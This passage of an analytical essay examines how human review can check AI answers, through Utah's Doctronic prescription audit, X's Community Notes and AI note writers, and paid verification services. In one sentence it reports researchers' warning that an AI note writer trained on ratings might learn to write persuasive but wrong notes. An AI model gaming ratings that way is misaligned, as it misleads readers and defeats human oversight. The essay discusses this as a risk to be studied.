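Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers also question 8.5% of the correct ones, they question about 9% of all recommendations. They also question about 9% if 10% are wrong and they question 3.3% of the correct ones. The same 9% could therefore come from systems with very different error rates, depending on how often reviewers question correct recommendations.

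The second opinions don't settle the matter. The second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the cases that the first had questioned, so physicians evidently differ a good deal over how much information a renewal needs. But because the second physician reviewed only questioned cases, the second review could only raise the approval rate. A second physician reviewing the 655 approved renewals would probably have objected to some of them. According to the slides for the board, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians can agree because they both overlooked the same thing.

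The reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so both can easily overlook something the AI was never told. The woman with the sore knee could use this service, since lisinopril, ibuprofen and several water pills are all on its list. If she asks to renew her lisinopril and forgets to mention the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the audit would count this as agreement. According to the state's own memo, a record of dispensed drugs lacks much of what a full medical record may show, including kidney function, a new diagnosis or a recent pregnancy. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or book a free telehealth appointment, but leave them free to decline both.

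The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the medical board in June that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It wants evaluators to count the clinically important problems that the AI misses in representative patients. It also warned that reviewers may trust the AI too readily (the automation bias that earlier experiments found). The first results came from Doctronic's own physicians, who might also have been reluctant to fault their employer's product. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

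A better audit would have two physicians judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and a third settle their disagreements. It would also include planted errors to measure how many the physicians catch. It would compare the information the AI had with the full medical record for at least some patients. Doing all this for every renewal would take far too much time, but two independent five-minute reviews of 250 cases take only about 42 hours in total.

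### The patients an average leaves out

An audit can also get the average error rate right and still miss a group of people for whom the AI is dangerous. Suppose 1% of users take a blood thinner, and the AI is wrong for 20% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.7%, which looks acceptable. A random sample of 250 users would include only two or three people on blood thinners, and more often than not the AI would have made no mistakes with them.

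The usual remedy is to sample each group separately. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 300 clean checks per group, so 50 groups need 15,000 checks, or 500 hours. In Utah, 1,250 patients spread evenly over 190 drugs would be about seven per drug, and seven clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 35%. (That figure comes from the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for numbers this small.) So it matters that the threshold is 250 patients, not 250 per class.

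Experts can sometimes spot a dangerous group before a sample reveals it. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the state proposed in its memo to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed asking patients on certain blood thinners questions about bleeding before each refill, and sending the case to a physician if they answered "yes" to any of them. An experienced pharmacist can suggest such a rule in minutes, while a random audit might take years to include enough flecainide patients to justify it.

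A sample also represents only the people it came from. The first 250 patients are early adopters, who may be healthier or better with computers than those who come later. The memo acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users." A sample is unlikely to include anyone trying to trick the system. Outside specialists who tried to do so in a separate test, known as red teaming, found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's AI, although the state thinks its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

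### After an update

The AI may also change. An audit of one version guarantees nothing about the next, which may make different mistakes even if it scores better on average. If a company updates its model every month and wants to show an error rate below 0.1% each time, it needs to check 3,000 answers a month and find no errors.

This problem could arise in Utah. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its escalations overly cautious. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the earlier one escalated, and its approvals in those cases are untested. The agreement provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but it doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart after a change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, made a related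 point in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she warned that once an organization has adopted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

To audit a new version of a model, a company can ask it the old audit questions and have experts check only the answers that changed in substance. If a tenth of 3,000 answers changed, checking them would take ten hours instead of 100. The company should still add new questions, because developers may have used the old ones to improve the model, which would make it look better than it is.

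### Too late for the person who asked

Even a perfect audit doesn't by itself help most of the people who get bad answers. With random checks in the running example, about 33 errors occur for every one that experts catch. The other 32 people benefit only if the company uses the caught error to find them. The audit prevents later errors only if the company fixes the AI or stops it from answering that kind of question.

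A late check helps less when people act quickly on the answer. A physician who reviews a 90-day blood pressure prescription the day after the AI renews it can still call the patient, and a day of the wrong pills will usually do little harm. So Phase Two in Utah protects individual patients as well as measuring the AI. But a chatbot user may take the ibuprofen within minutes of reading the answer, and the company may have no way to contact them, or no agreed duty to do so.

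Sampling also raises a question of fairness. If an audit shows that an AI is wrong for 1 user in 1,000, and that the physicians available to most people are wrong more often, then releasing its answers without expert review would be better for users as a whole than withholding them. But a user who got a wrong answer could still fairly complain that an expert would have caught the mistake in two minutes. Sampling makes sense when checking every answer would take experts away from people who need them more, or when the likely harm is small. It is much harder to defend when a wrong answer could kill someone, which is a reason to combine it with triage by risk.

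### Checking an answer once and using it many times

A service can use one check for many people by storing the approved answer and giving it to anyone who asks the same question. Suppose 200,000 out of a million answers respond to the same 5,000 general questions, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food. Experts could spend ten minutes on each question, or 833 hours in all. That would be 15 seconds of expert time for each of the 200,000 people who got a checked answer, and more people could ask the same questions without adding any work for the experts.

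If an expert misses an error in a stored answer, everyone who asks gets that error, whereas an AI that writes a new answer each time may get some of them right. Someone also has to withdraw stored answers when medical advice changes. But one correction fixes a stored answer for everybody, and a company can afford to have two or three experts check an answer that 10,000 people will read.

Personal questions limit how far this can go. The 190 or so drugs on Utah's list form about 18,000 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, experts could check them all in 3,000 hours, and databases of drug interactions already store much of this work. But the woman with the sore knee takes two drugs and wants to add a third, so she needs an answer about all three together. The list yields about 1.1 million sets of three, which would take nearly 190,000 hours to check at the same rate, even before anyone considers age,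 dose or kidney function.

Software also has to match her question with the right stored answer. If she types only "can I take ibuprofen for a few weeks?", it might return an answer that an expert approved for a healthy 30-year-old, which would be the wrong answer for her even if every sentence in it were correct.

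## Can volunteers do the checking, as in Community Notes?

Even a stored answer needs an expert to approve it first. Volunteers far outnumber experts, and on the social network X they already check other people's posts. X's *Community Notes* program, which began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, adds short corrections to misleading posts. About 1.3 million people had enrolled by November 2025, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (2025), an analysis by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Meta and TikTok have introduced similar programs. X relies on agreement among volunteers who usually disagree, and doesn't ask them for any qualifications.

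### How X decides which notes to show

To join, people need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. Under rules from 2022, newcomers begin by rating other people's notes and may write their own once they have a good enough rating record. Those who keep writing notes that raters reject can temporarily lose the right to write.

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and these ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Software recalculates each note's score every hour. If the score is high enough, X shows the note below the post to everyone. If raters clearly reject the note, its status becomes "not helpful", and otherwise it stays at "needs more ratings". X locks the status two weeks after the volunteer submits the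 note.

With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could approve whatever it liked. X instead uses a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of it, a formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

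The overall mean, μ, is how favorably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept, i_u, is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater factor, f_u, is the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor, f_n, is the note's slant. If the two factors have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that remains after accounting for these terms, and it serves as the note's score.

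The software infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any data on people's politics. In practice, the factors correspond closely to left and right. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear on X, and it must also pass some further tests.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and the rater factor is −1 for everyone on the left and +1 for everyone on the right. Ninety people on the left rate a note helpful and ten on the right rate it not helpful. To predict these ratings, the model needs

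$$0.3 + i_n - f_n = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations gives an i_n of 0.2, and f_n is then −0.5. The note fails although 90% of its raters liked it.

Now suppose 50 people on each side rate another note, and on each side 40 find it helpful and 10 don't. The average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so the note factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, which is high enough for the note to pass with only 80% approval.

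If only people on the left rate a note, and they all like it, the ratings alone can't show whether the note is good or just appeals to the left. The software penalizes large values five times as heavily for the note intercept as for the note factor. It therefore fits these ratings with a factor of about −0.58 and an intercept of about 0.12, well short of the 0.40 threshold.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. If k people rate a note, and their ratings are on average r̄ higher than the model would otherwise expect, Laprevotte shows that the intercept is roughly

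$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k+9}$$

Every note in effect starts with nine average ratings. The note with 80% approval on both sides has an r̄ of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that everyone on both sides likes has an r̄ of 0.7 and needs 12.

### Fourteen days or fifteen hours?

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analyzed all 1.76 million notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and March 2025, and found that X left more than 90% of them unpublished. The published share of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025.

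Some of these notes were bad, and others pleased only one side. But many lacked raters. By early 2025, 17% of English notes had received no ratings, up from 8% in 2024. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes still waiting for ratings that met every other main condition for publication. A third of them had good enough ratings but too few. Waiting longer would not have helped most of these, since 69% of the older ones got no more ratings from established raters after their first three days.

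Published notes also arrive late, but estimates of the delay differ widely. DDIA reports an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. De la Fuente and colleagues at ISD found a median of 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025.

ISD measured the time from the misleading post to the appearance of a note, and included only English posts that got one. DDIA measured from the note's submission, which comes later, so its figure should be shorter. The gap is partly due to comparing an average with a median, since a few very slow notes raise an average a lot, but that probably doesn't explain two weeks. In later data from the think tank R Street, notes that reached a verdict took a median of about 6 hours from submission and an average of 21 to 22 hours.

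More likely, DDIA measured the time until X locked a note's status, which happens two weeks after the note's submission. DDIA doesn't say this, but it describes its figure as the time until X has published a note "in a definite way". If this explanation is right, most readers saw the notes long before the 14 days were up, and ISD's figure better reflects how long they waited.

Fifteen hours is still slow for a social network. Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that a post has typically received about 80% of its engagement by the time a note appears. Delays can be much longer in a crisis. ISD examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% ever showed a note, after a median of 46 hours.

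### AI starts writing the notes

In 2025, Li and colleagues, including members of X's Community Notes team, proposed that AI should write notes alongside people but that only people should rate them. They argued that readers trust the program because of the people who judge the notes, whoever drafts them. They also warned that AI could write more notes than volunteers had time to rate, and that an AI that learned from ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that were wrong. X let the first AI writer into the program that September.

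Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on the live platform from November 2025 through January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence about a post that users had flagged. A second model decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 7% because there was too little evidence. The researchers compared the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

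X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could only write about a post after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to come later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). Since the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings, Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the 0-to-1 scale. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

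They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still did better, with an average score of 0.21 against 0.18. In this smaller sample, AI notes were also slightly more likely to qualify for publication, but that difference could be due to chance.

Raters, who can attach reasons to their ratings, credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human notes. Among those who found fault, 37% said the AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally, compared with 26% for human notes. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). The AI's advantage with raters, who may not know the facts themselves, therefore seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy.

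R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 423,915 notes in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. In this data, the AI notes did much better than the human ones.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Published, all posts (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes that reached a verdict (R Street) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
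| Ratings used per published note (R Street) | 304 | 908 |

The two studies get opposite results on whether AI or human notes have the larger share published because their human notes are so different. AI writers get posts that many users have already questioned, which are more likely to need a note and to attract raters. People can write notes about anything, and R Street's human notes include many about cryptocurrency spam. DDIA had earlier found one apparently automated account that submitted over 43,000 notes about crypto scams, of which X published 3.1%. So R Street's comparison is better evidence of which notes are worth a rater's time than of who writes better notes.

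AI writers were soon producing a large share of the notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, counted the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026 and found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of them. A public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows AI's daily share of published notes peaking at 58.8% on May 5, including notes that AI and people wrote together.

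The eight probably included some of X's own accounts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's team runs from several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the published ones.

### Did the bottleneck move to the raters?

Unrated notes were already piling up before the first AI writer arrived, and the number of people rating notes each month had been roughly flat for two years when ISD's count ended in October 2025. Indicator reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. Volunteers were slightly more likely to write again if X published their first note, so a shortage of raters, which can keep notes from being published, may also drive writers away.

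AI ended the shortage of note writers without adding any raters. Published notes still rose, despite the risk of overwhelming the volunteers who rate them. Miller and colleagues report that X was publishing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before AI writers joined. People were still submitting 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month during R Street's study, so human writing had not collapsed, at least by early 2026.

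Much of the increase came from using ratings more carefully. In June, X's AI writer produced 52% of published notes, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It therefore had almost four times as many published notes per rating as other writers. These figures come from the team that built it, but R Street also found a threefold advantage for AI writers in general over human writers.

Miller and colleagues explain where the savings come from. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its record. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may submit 500. X's writer therefore tries to predict which posts will get a published note. In June its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. A model discarded 83% before the AI drafted anything, and further filters rejected most of the drafts. The writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts,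 and X published notes on 946 of them. The writer also checks its notes' ratings every minute and deletes any notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This is triage of volunteers' time instead of experts' time. It reduces the harm from the shortage but doesn't end it. Ten ratings is effectively the minimum for publication, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer. R Street estimates that if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected AI notes from its study period, X would publish about 6,200 of them. That seems optimistic, because it assumes neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters.

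X could also require fewer ratings before publishing a note. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of at least five notes that X has already published. When he replayed 857,256 notes under this rule, it added 35,945 to those X had published. Notes published under both systems appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under Laprevotte's rule. Among randomly selected users who rated the extra notes helpful or not helpful, 86% chose helpful, compared with 91% for the notes X had published.

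But requiring fewer ratings makes the system easier to cheat. If X added the rule to its current system, five established accounts working together could push through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% now. One reason to require many ratings is to protect readers from this, so some of the volunteers' time is needed only because almost anyone can rate.

Volunteer checking takes a lot of time. R Street assumes 1.5 minutes per rating, so the 304 ratings for every AI note that X publishes take volunteers 7.6 hours. For human notes, the figure is nearly 23 hours. These totals include time spent rating notes that fail, but even ten ratings take 15 minutes, several times longer than the two-minute expert check in the earlier examples. Volunteer checking is cheap only because X doesn't pay the volunteers.

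### One reader instead of a million

On X, a single note can be worth hours of volunteer time because it may inform a million readers. When a chatbot tells one woman that she can take ibuprofen for her knee, a correction helps only her. She also might not want ten strangers to read about her blood pressure.

Volunteers would also supply too few ratings. R Street's data contain 35.5 million ratings over about seven months, or roughly 170,000 a day. At ten ratings per answer, that is enough to judge 17,000 answers a day, or one for every 2,400 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health. A verdict that comes six hours after someone asks about pills is also too late if they have already taken them.

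With a public post, there is also no need to find the right expert, because a post with enough readers reaches one by chance. If one reader in a thousand is a pharmacist, a post with 50,000 readers reaches about 50 pharmacists, any of whom can write a note. A private answer reaches only the person who asked the question, and she asked because she didn't know the answer.

### Can agreement stand in for expertise?

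Volunteers can apparently do the checking sometimes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, though the volunteers who wrote them had no medical credentials.

But they had help from people who knew the subject. Vaccine claims on social media tend to repeat, and scientists and professional fact-checkers have already answered many of them in public. A volunteer can link to that work, and raters can check whether the note matches it. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita, which found that fact-checkers were the third most cited kind of source in Community Notes. Notes that linked to them appeared 90 minutes sooner on average. The volunteers were mostly passing on expertise, which they can't do when no expert has written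 about the particular combination of drugs and illnesses in a user's question.

The accuracy of published notes also doesn't show how many good notes X withholds. ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 notes with the most ratings on the 2024 US elections and judged 11 of them accurate and necessary, but X had published only two of the 11. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes on US election misinformation. On divisive subjects, then, requiring agreement keeps many true corrections from being published.

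The opposite danger arises on a question like the one about ibuprofen, where left and right have no reason to disagree. The factors in the formula then have almost no effect, and the score becomes little more than a popularity vote. Raters of every political view would probably like the answer "Yes, with food" if it linked to a real page about ibuprofen and the stomach. If none of them knows about the water pill, their shared ignorance raises the note intercept and therefore the score. The algorithm can correct for biases that differ between raters but not for a mistake they all make.

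With enough ratings to detect the divide, the algorithm could bridge lay people and pharmacists instead of left and right, but it would then reject some correct answers along with bad ones. Suppose 90 lay people liked the ibuprofen answer and ten pharmacists rejected it. As in the first example, the score would be 0.2 and the bad answer would fail. But the correct answer, "not before you talk to your doctor", would also score 0.2 if the pharmacists approved it and the lay people found it unhelpful. A bridging algorithm gives both sides a veto, which makes sense between political camps, since neither is an authority on the facts, but not between people who know how the drugs interact and people who don't. A service could count only the pharmacists' ratings, but then it would need as many pharmacists as before.

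### Rating the AI's own words

Community Notes is already a large public scheme for rating AI text. Each AI-written note, which X labels as such, is in effect a short answer to the question "Is this post misleading?" Volunteers gave the 31,464 AI notes in R Street's study about 1.7 million ratings.

X has also begun to involve volunteers earlier. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies "collaborative notes", in which an AI drafts a note on a flagged post and human contributors rate the draft. According to the tracker of helpful notes, the AI starts a note when users with a strong record request one, and contributors then refine it. A chatbot company could do the same for answers that many people read, such as the stored answers to general questions, by letting readers rate them and say what is missing.

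For those answers, volunteers would be more useful for raising doubts than for giving approval. X's users can request a note on a post they find suspicious, and X collects the most requested posts in a feed for AI writers. In June the feed held only about 428 posts a day, but it included 24% of the posts with published notes written by people. So requests from ordinary readers can narrow a search a great deal, even if they miss most of the posts that matter.

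Volunteers also don't need to reach a consensus to raise a doubt. If 10,000 people read a stored answer about ibuprofen, a few of them will probably be nurses or pharmacists, and one specific objection about water pills is reason enough to send the answer back to an expert. Some objections would be false alarms, perhaps including some from people with something to sell, but an expert can dismiss most of those quickly. Volunteers can't check an answer written for one woman about her own three drugs, because nobody else reads it.

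## What does a paid verification service give the user?

A professional might read that woman's answer for money. JustAnswer, a US company that has connected customers with paid professionals since 2003, began offering ratings of AI answers through a service called Pearl. According to JustAnswer's *New free service ensures AI answers are vetted by verified human experts* (2024), a user typed a question at Pearl.com, got an answer from ChatGPT and could ask for a free review. Pearl sent the conversation to a doctor, lawyer, accountant or other professional, who gave the answer a "Trust Score" from 1 to 5. Users who were still worried could pay to talk to an expert.

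JustAnswer promised no response time at launch and did not say who would be liable for a wrong score. It had about 12,000 experts in more than 150 categories. If all of them had been physicians who spent 30 hours a week on two-minute checks, they could have checked 10.8 million answers a week, or about half a percent of the two billion weekly health messages assumed earlier.

A score is also less useful than a correction. If a doctor gives the answer "yes, with food" a 3, the woman with the sore knee learns that something may be wrong but not what, and she has to pay to find out.

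By January 2026, Pearl was promoting itself as an AI search engine with humans who answer follow-up questions and check facts (Michigan Public, *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'*, 2026). It also lets other companies' AI systems pass conversations to its experts (Pearl, *Trusting AI alone?*, 2025).

### A doctor joins the chat

Counsel Health, a US company, offers a free medical chatbot and charges $29 to add a doctor to the conversation for seven days, or $199 a year for unlimited visits. Doctors are available from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day and usually join in under 15 minutes. The service also connects the user's medical records, so the doctor might see the water pill and the last kidney test even if the woman doesn't mention them.

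It is hard to tell how many of Counsel Health's conversations a doctor looks at. *Counsel Health Launches Counsel Studio* (Pennic, 2026) reports the company's claim that physicians "supervise every interaction". But the company tells health plans that the AI's answers are instantaneous and that a doctor can join "if medically necessary", so a doctor can't have approved every answer before the user reads it.

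Counsel also says it resolves 96% of issues "without escalation or claim submission". That figure probably includes cases that its own doctors resolved, so more than 4% of issues may reach a doctor. Counsel's two-minute response time is how long a user waits for a physician, not how long the physician spends reading.

A doctor who joins the chat is presumably liable for malpractice in the usual way. It is less clear who is liable if the chatbot gives bad advice and the user never adds a doctor.

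Counsel was operating in 44 states in October, according to Pennic (2026), in *Counsel Health Launches AI-Native Weight Management Program*. In November Oura, which makes health-tracking smart rings, announced plans to buy Counsel for $625 million (Reuter (2026), in *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy*).

### Thirty-six seconds for £2

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses AI to help people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, and it takes legal responsibility for the AI's work. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the process. The user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can prepare a court claim and the papers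 for a trial. The user must approve each step.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and requires the firm to carry insurance. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it.

When the firm launched, co-founder Philip Young said he was "checking everything" but expected to move to sampling riskier work (Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025)). He was still reviewing every document in August 2026, according to *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a profile in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. The profile calls him the firm's only lawyer and says some reviews take only seconds. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) says instead that no human lawyer helped prepare the documents for the firm's first trial. The two accounts conflict, unless Owens means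 only the drafting.

The platform handled about 700 claims in the 15 months to August. If each claim produced ten documents and each document took five minutes to review, Young spent about nine hours a week reviewing. With ten times as many claims, he would need about 90 hours a week, so he would have to review only a sample, hire other reviewers or read faster.

The price also limits how long the review can take. The barrister who argued the firm's first trial normally charges £200 an hour. At that rate, £2 pays for 36 seconds and £7.50 for two and a quarter minutes, even if the software costs nothing. A few seconds may be enough for a standard reminder that contains a name, a date and a sum, but not for a witness statement.

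In May 2026, the firm won that trial, which was over £7,000 in unpaid fees. The barrister thought the papers were good, but he had to send back an interest calculation because it was wrong. If Young had already reviewed the calculation, he missed the error. Software that redoes the arithmetic could have caught it.

### Is a check worth $29?

To the user, a check is worth the harm it can be expected to avoid, which is p × d × H in the triage formula. With the figures used there, checking the answer about a rash is worth $16, so $29 is too much. Checking the answer about combining two drugs is worth $180. (A Counsel visit may also include a prescription or a lab test, which could justify the price by itself.)

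The value depends heavily on how carefully the doctor reads. The table assumes that doctors cost the company $120 an hour and that they catch 30% of errors in two minutes, 60% in five and 80% in ten. The 60% rate comes from the earlier example, and the other two are guesses.

| Minutes per check | Company's income per doctor hour | Left from $29 after paying the doctor | Value to the user, drug question |
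|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $870 | $25 | $90 |
| 5 | $348 | $19 | $180 |
| 10 | $174 | $9 | $240 |

If the company cuts the check from ten minutes to two, it keeps $16 more and the user loses $150 of protection. The user usually gets the same verdict either way, because most answers are fine. The company's actual profit is smaller than the table shows, because a visit includes a week of follow-up messages and the company also pays doctors while they wait for the next user.

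### Paying for something you can't judge

An expert check is a clear case of a *credence good*, which is a good or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. A user who could judge the check wouldn't have needed it. By contrast, shoppers can see the color of a shirt before they buy it, and they can judge a can of soup by eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, gave the example of removing an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

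*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how sellers can exploit this by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work they didn't do. A verification service could only glance at an answer, recommend a needless follow-up, or bill a glance as a full review.

How the user pays affects which of these is most tempting. Counsel charges $29 a visit, so it earns more when visits are short and frequent. Its chatbot also helps sell visits, since users can pay for one when it recommends seeing a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions* (2026). Members who have already paid $199 bring in nothing extra when they ask for a doctor, so Counsel gains if they ask less often. Pearl's scores are free, but a low one may persuade the user to buy a consultation.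 This isn't evidence that these companies' doctors or experts behave badly, but a user would have trouble noticing if they did.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices can remove the temptation if the buyer can see how much work the seller did and the seller earns the same profit however much that is. In the table's example, a profit of $19 per check would mean charging $23 for two minutes, $29 for five and $39 for ten, so the company would have no reason to hurry. But the user would have to trust the company's record of the time, and a doctor can keep an answer open for ten minutes without reading it.

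*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for doing too little helped a great deal, while showing buyers what they had received or letting sellers build a reputation made little difference.

### Can anyone hold the checker to account?

Liability gives the company a reason to check carefully only if somebody discovers its mistakes. On the drug question, extending a check from two minutes to five costs the company $6 and avoids $90 of expected harm, so the extra time pays for itself if the company has to compensate at least one in fifteen of the users harmed by its doctors' mistakes. Going from five minutes to ten costs $10 and avoids $60, which pays for itself only if the company has to compensate at least one in six. A patient who learns of kidney damage a year later may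 not connect it with a chat about ibuprofen, so even one in fifteen could be optimistic.

Tax is easier in this respect. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, sells help from tax experts and has long promised to pay any penalty and interest caused by the experts' mistakes. A customer who underpays may eventually get a letter from the tax office identifying the mistake and its cost. But a customer who overpays because the expert missed a deduction may never find out.

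A license shows users that the checker is qualified, but not that the checker read the answer. *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (Slaughter and May, 2026) describes how Pinsent Masons, a large law firm full of licensed solicitors, misled the High Court this year with results from an AI search. The firm then referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. So a license does give a regulator some power after a mistake. Unlike anonymous raters on X, licensed checkers can lose their license, and fear of that probably makes them more careful.

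Court cases also involve an opponent who gains by finding errors, which private medical advice does not. This protects Garfield's users less than one might expect, because debtors contested only about 1% of its claims. The firm says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. This is good evidence that its letters get people paid, but weaker evidence that the letters are legally correct, since a debtor may pay a bad claim to avoid trouble.

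A verification service's reputation mostly reflects what customers can see. Counsel reports a satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 5, and the reviews on its website praise quick replies and reassurance. A doctor could provide both by glancing at the ibuprofen answer and saying it was fine.

Customers can find an unexpected charge on a card statement, but the statement won't show them that an expert checked an answer carelessly. In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued JustAnswer and its chief executive, alleging that the company offered expert advice for a joining fee of $1 or $5 and immediately charged a monthly subscription of $28 to $125 as well. The customers who complained had found the charge on their card statements. JustAnswer says it publishes its prices upfront and makes canceling simple. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case (MLex's *JustAnswer moves to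 dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026)).

### Why low scores are not an error rate

A service like Pearl could publish the share of answers its experts found wrong. This share would not measure the AI's overall error rate, because users choose which answers to submit.

Let p be the true share of answers that are wrong, and suppose users are r times as likely to submit a wrong answer as a right one. Then

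$$\text{share wrong among submitted answers} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-p)}$$

Let r be how many times as likely users are to submit a wrong answer as a right one, and suppose the experts find 40% of the submitted answers wrong. If r is 1, then 40% of all answers are wrong. If users are good at noticing errors and r is 10, only about 6% are wrong. If wrong answers tend to read well and tell users what they want to hear, so that r is one half, 57% are wrong. Nobody knows r. The calculation also assumes that the experts are always right, but a company that sells expert advice gains when the experts distrust the AI.

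A fixed set of questions avoids the problem of self-selection. In *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organization Which?, experts assessed six AI tools on the same 40 common questions. This tests the AI rather than the people who check it, but a similar organization could test a verification service by paying it to check answers that the organization already knows are wrong.

Three hundred such checks at $29 would cost $8,700. If the service caught 60% of the errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Checking 300 correct answers as well would show how often the experts raise false alarms or recommend needless follow-ups. Preparing the cases would probably cost more than buying the checks, because each needs a believable patient and a panel of doctors to agree on the right answer. A service that reads medical records is even harder to test,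 since the records would have to match the patient's story.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of Pearl, Counsel or Garfield. A user could learn from one how good the service's checks usually are, which is much more than she can learn now, though she still wouldn't know whether her own check was careful. Such a test is the only remedy here that doesn't require a harmed user to notice anything.

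### Who goes without?

Many people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor, and $29 is four hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. These people may have the most to gain from having an answer checked, since they are less likely to have a doctor who would catch a mistake later.

Selling checks one at a time also directs expert attention to people who are worried and can pay. A healthy member with a $199 plan can ask a doctor about every rash, while the woman with the sore knee may not think she needs a check. If a company takes in $348 for each hour of five-minute checks, it can afford to pay physicians more than many clinics do. Some physicians would presumably leave those clinics, and patients who can't pay for checks might then also wait longer for appointments.

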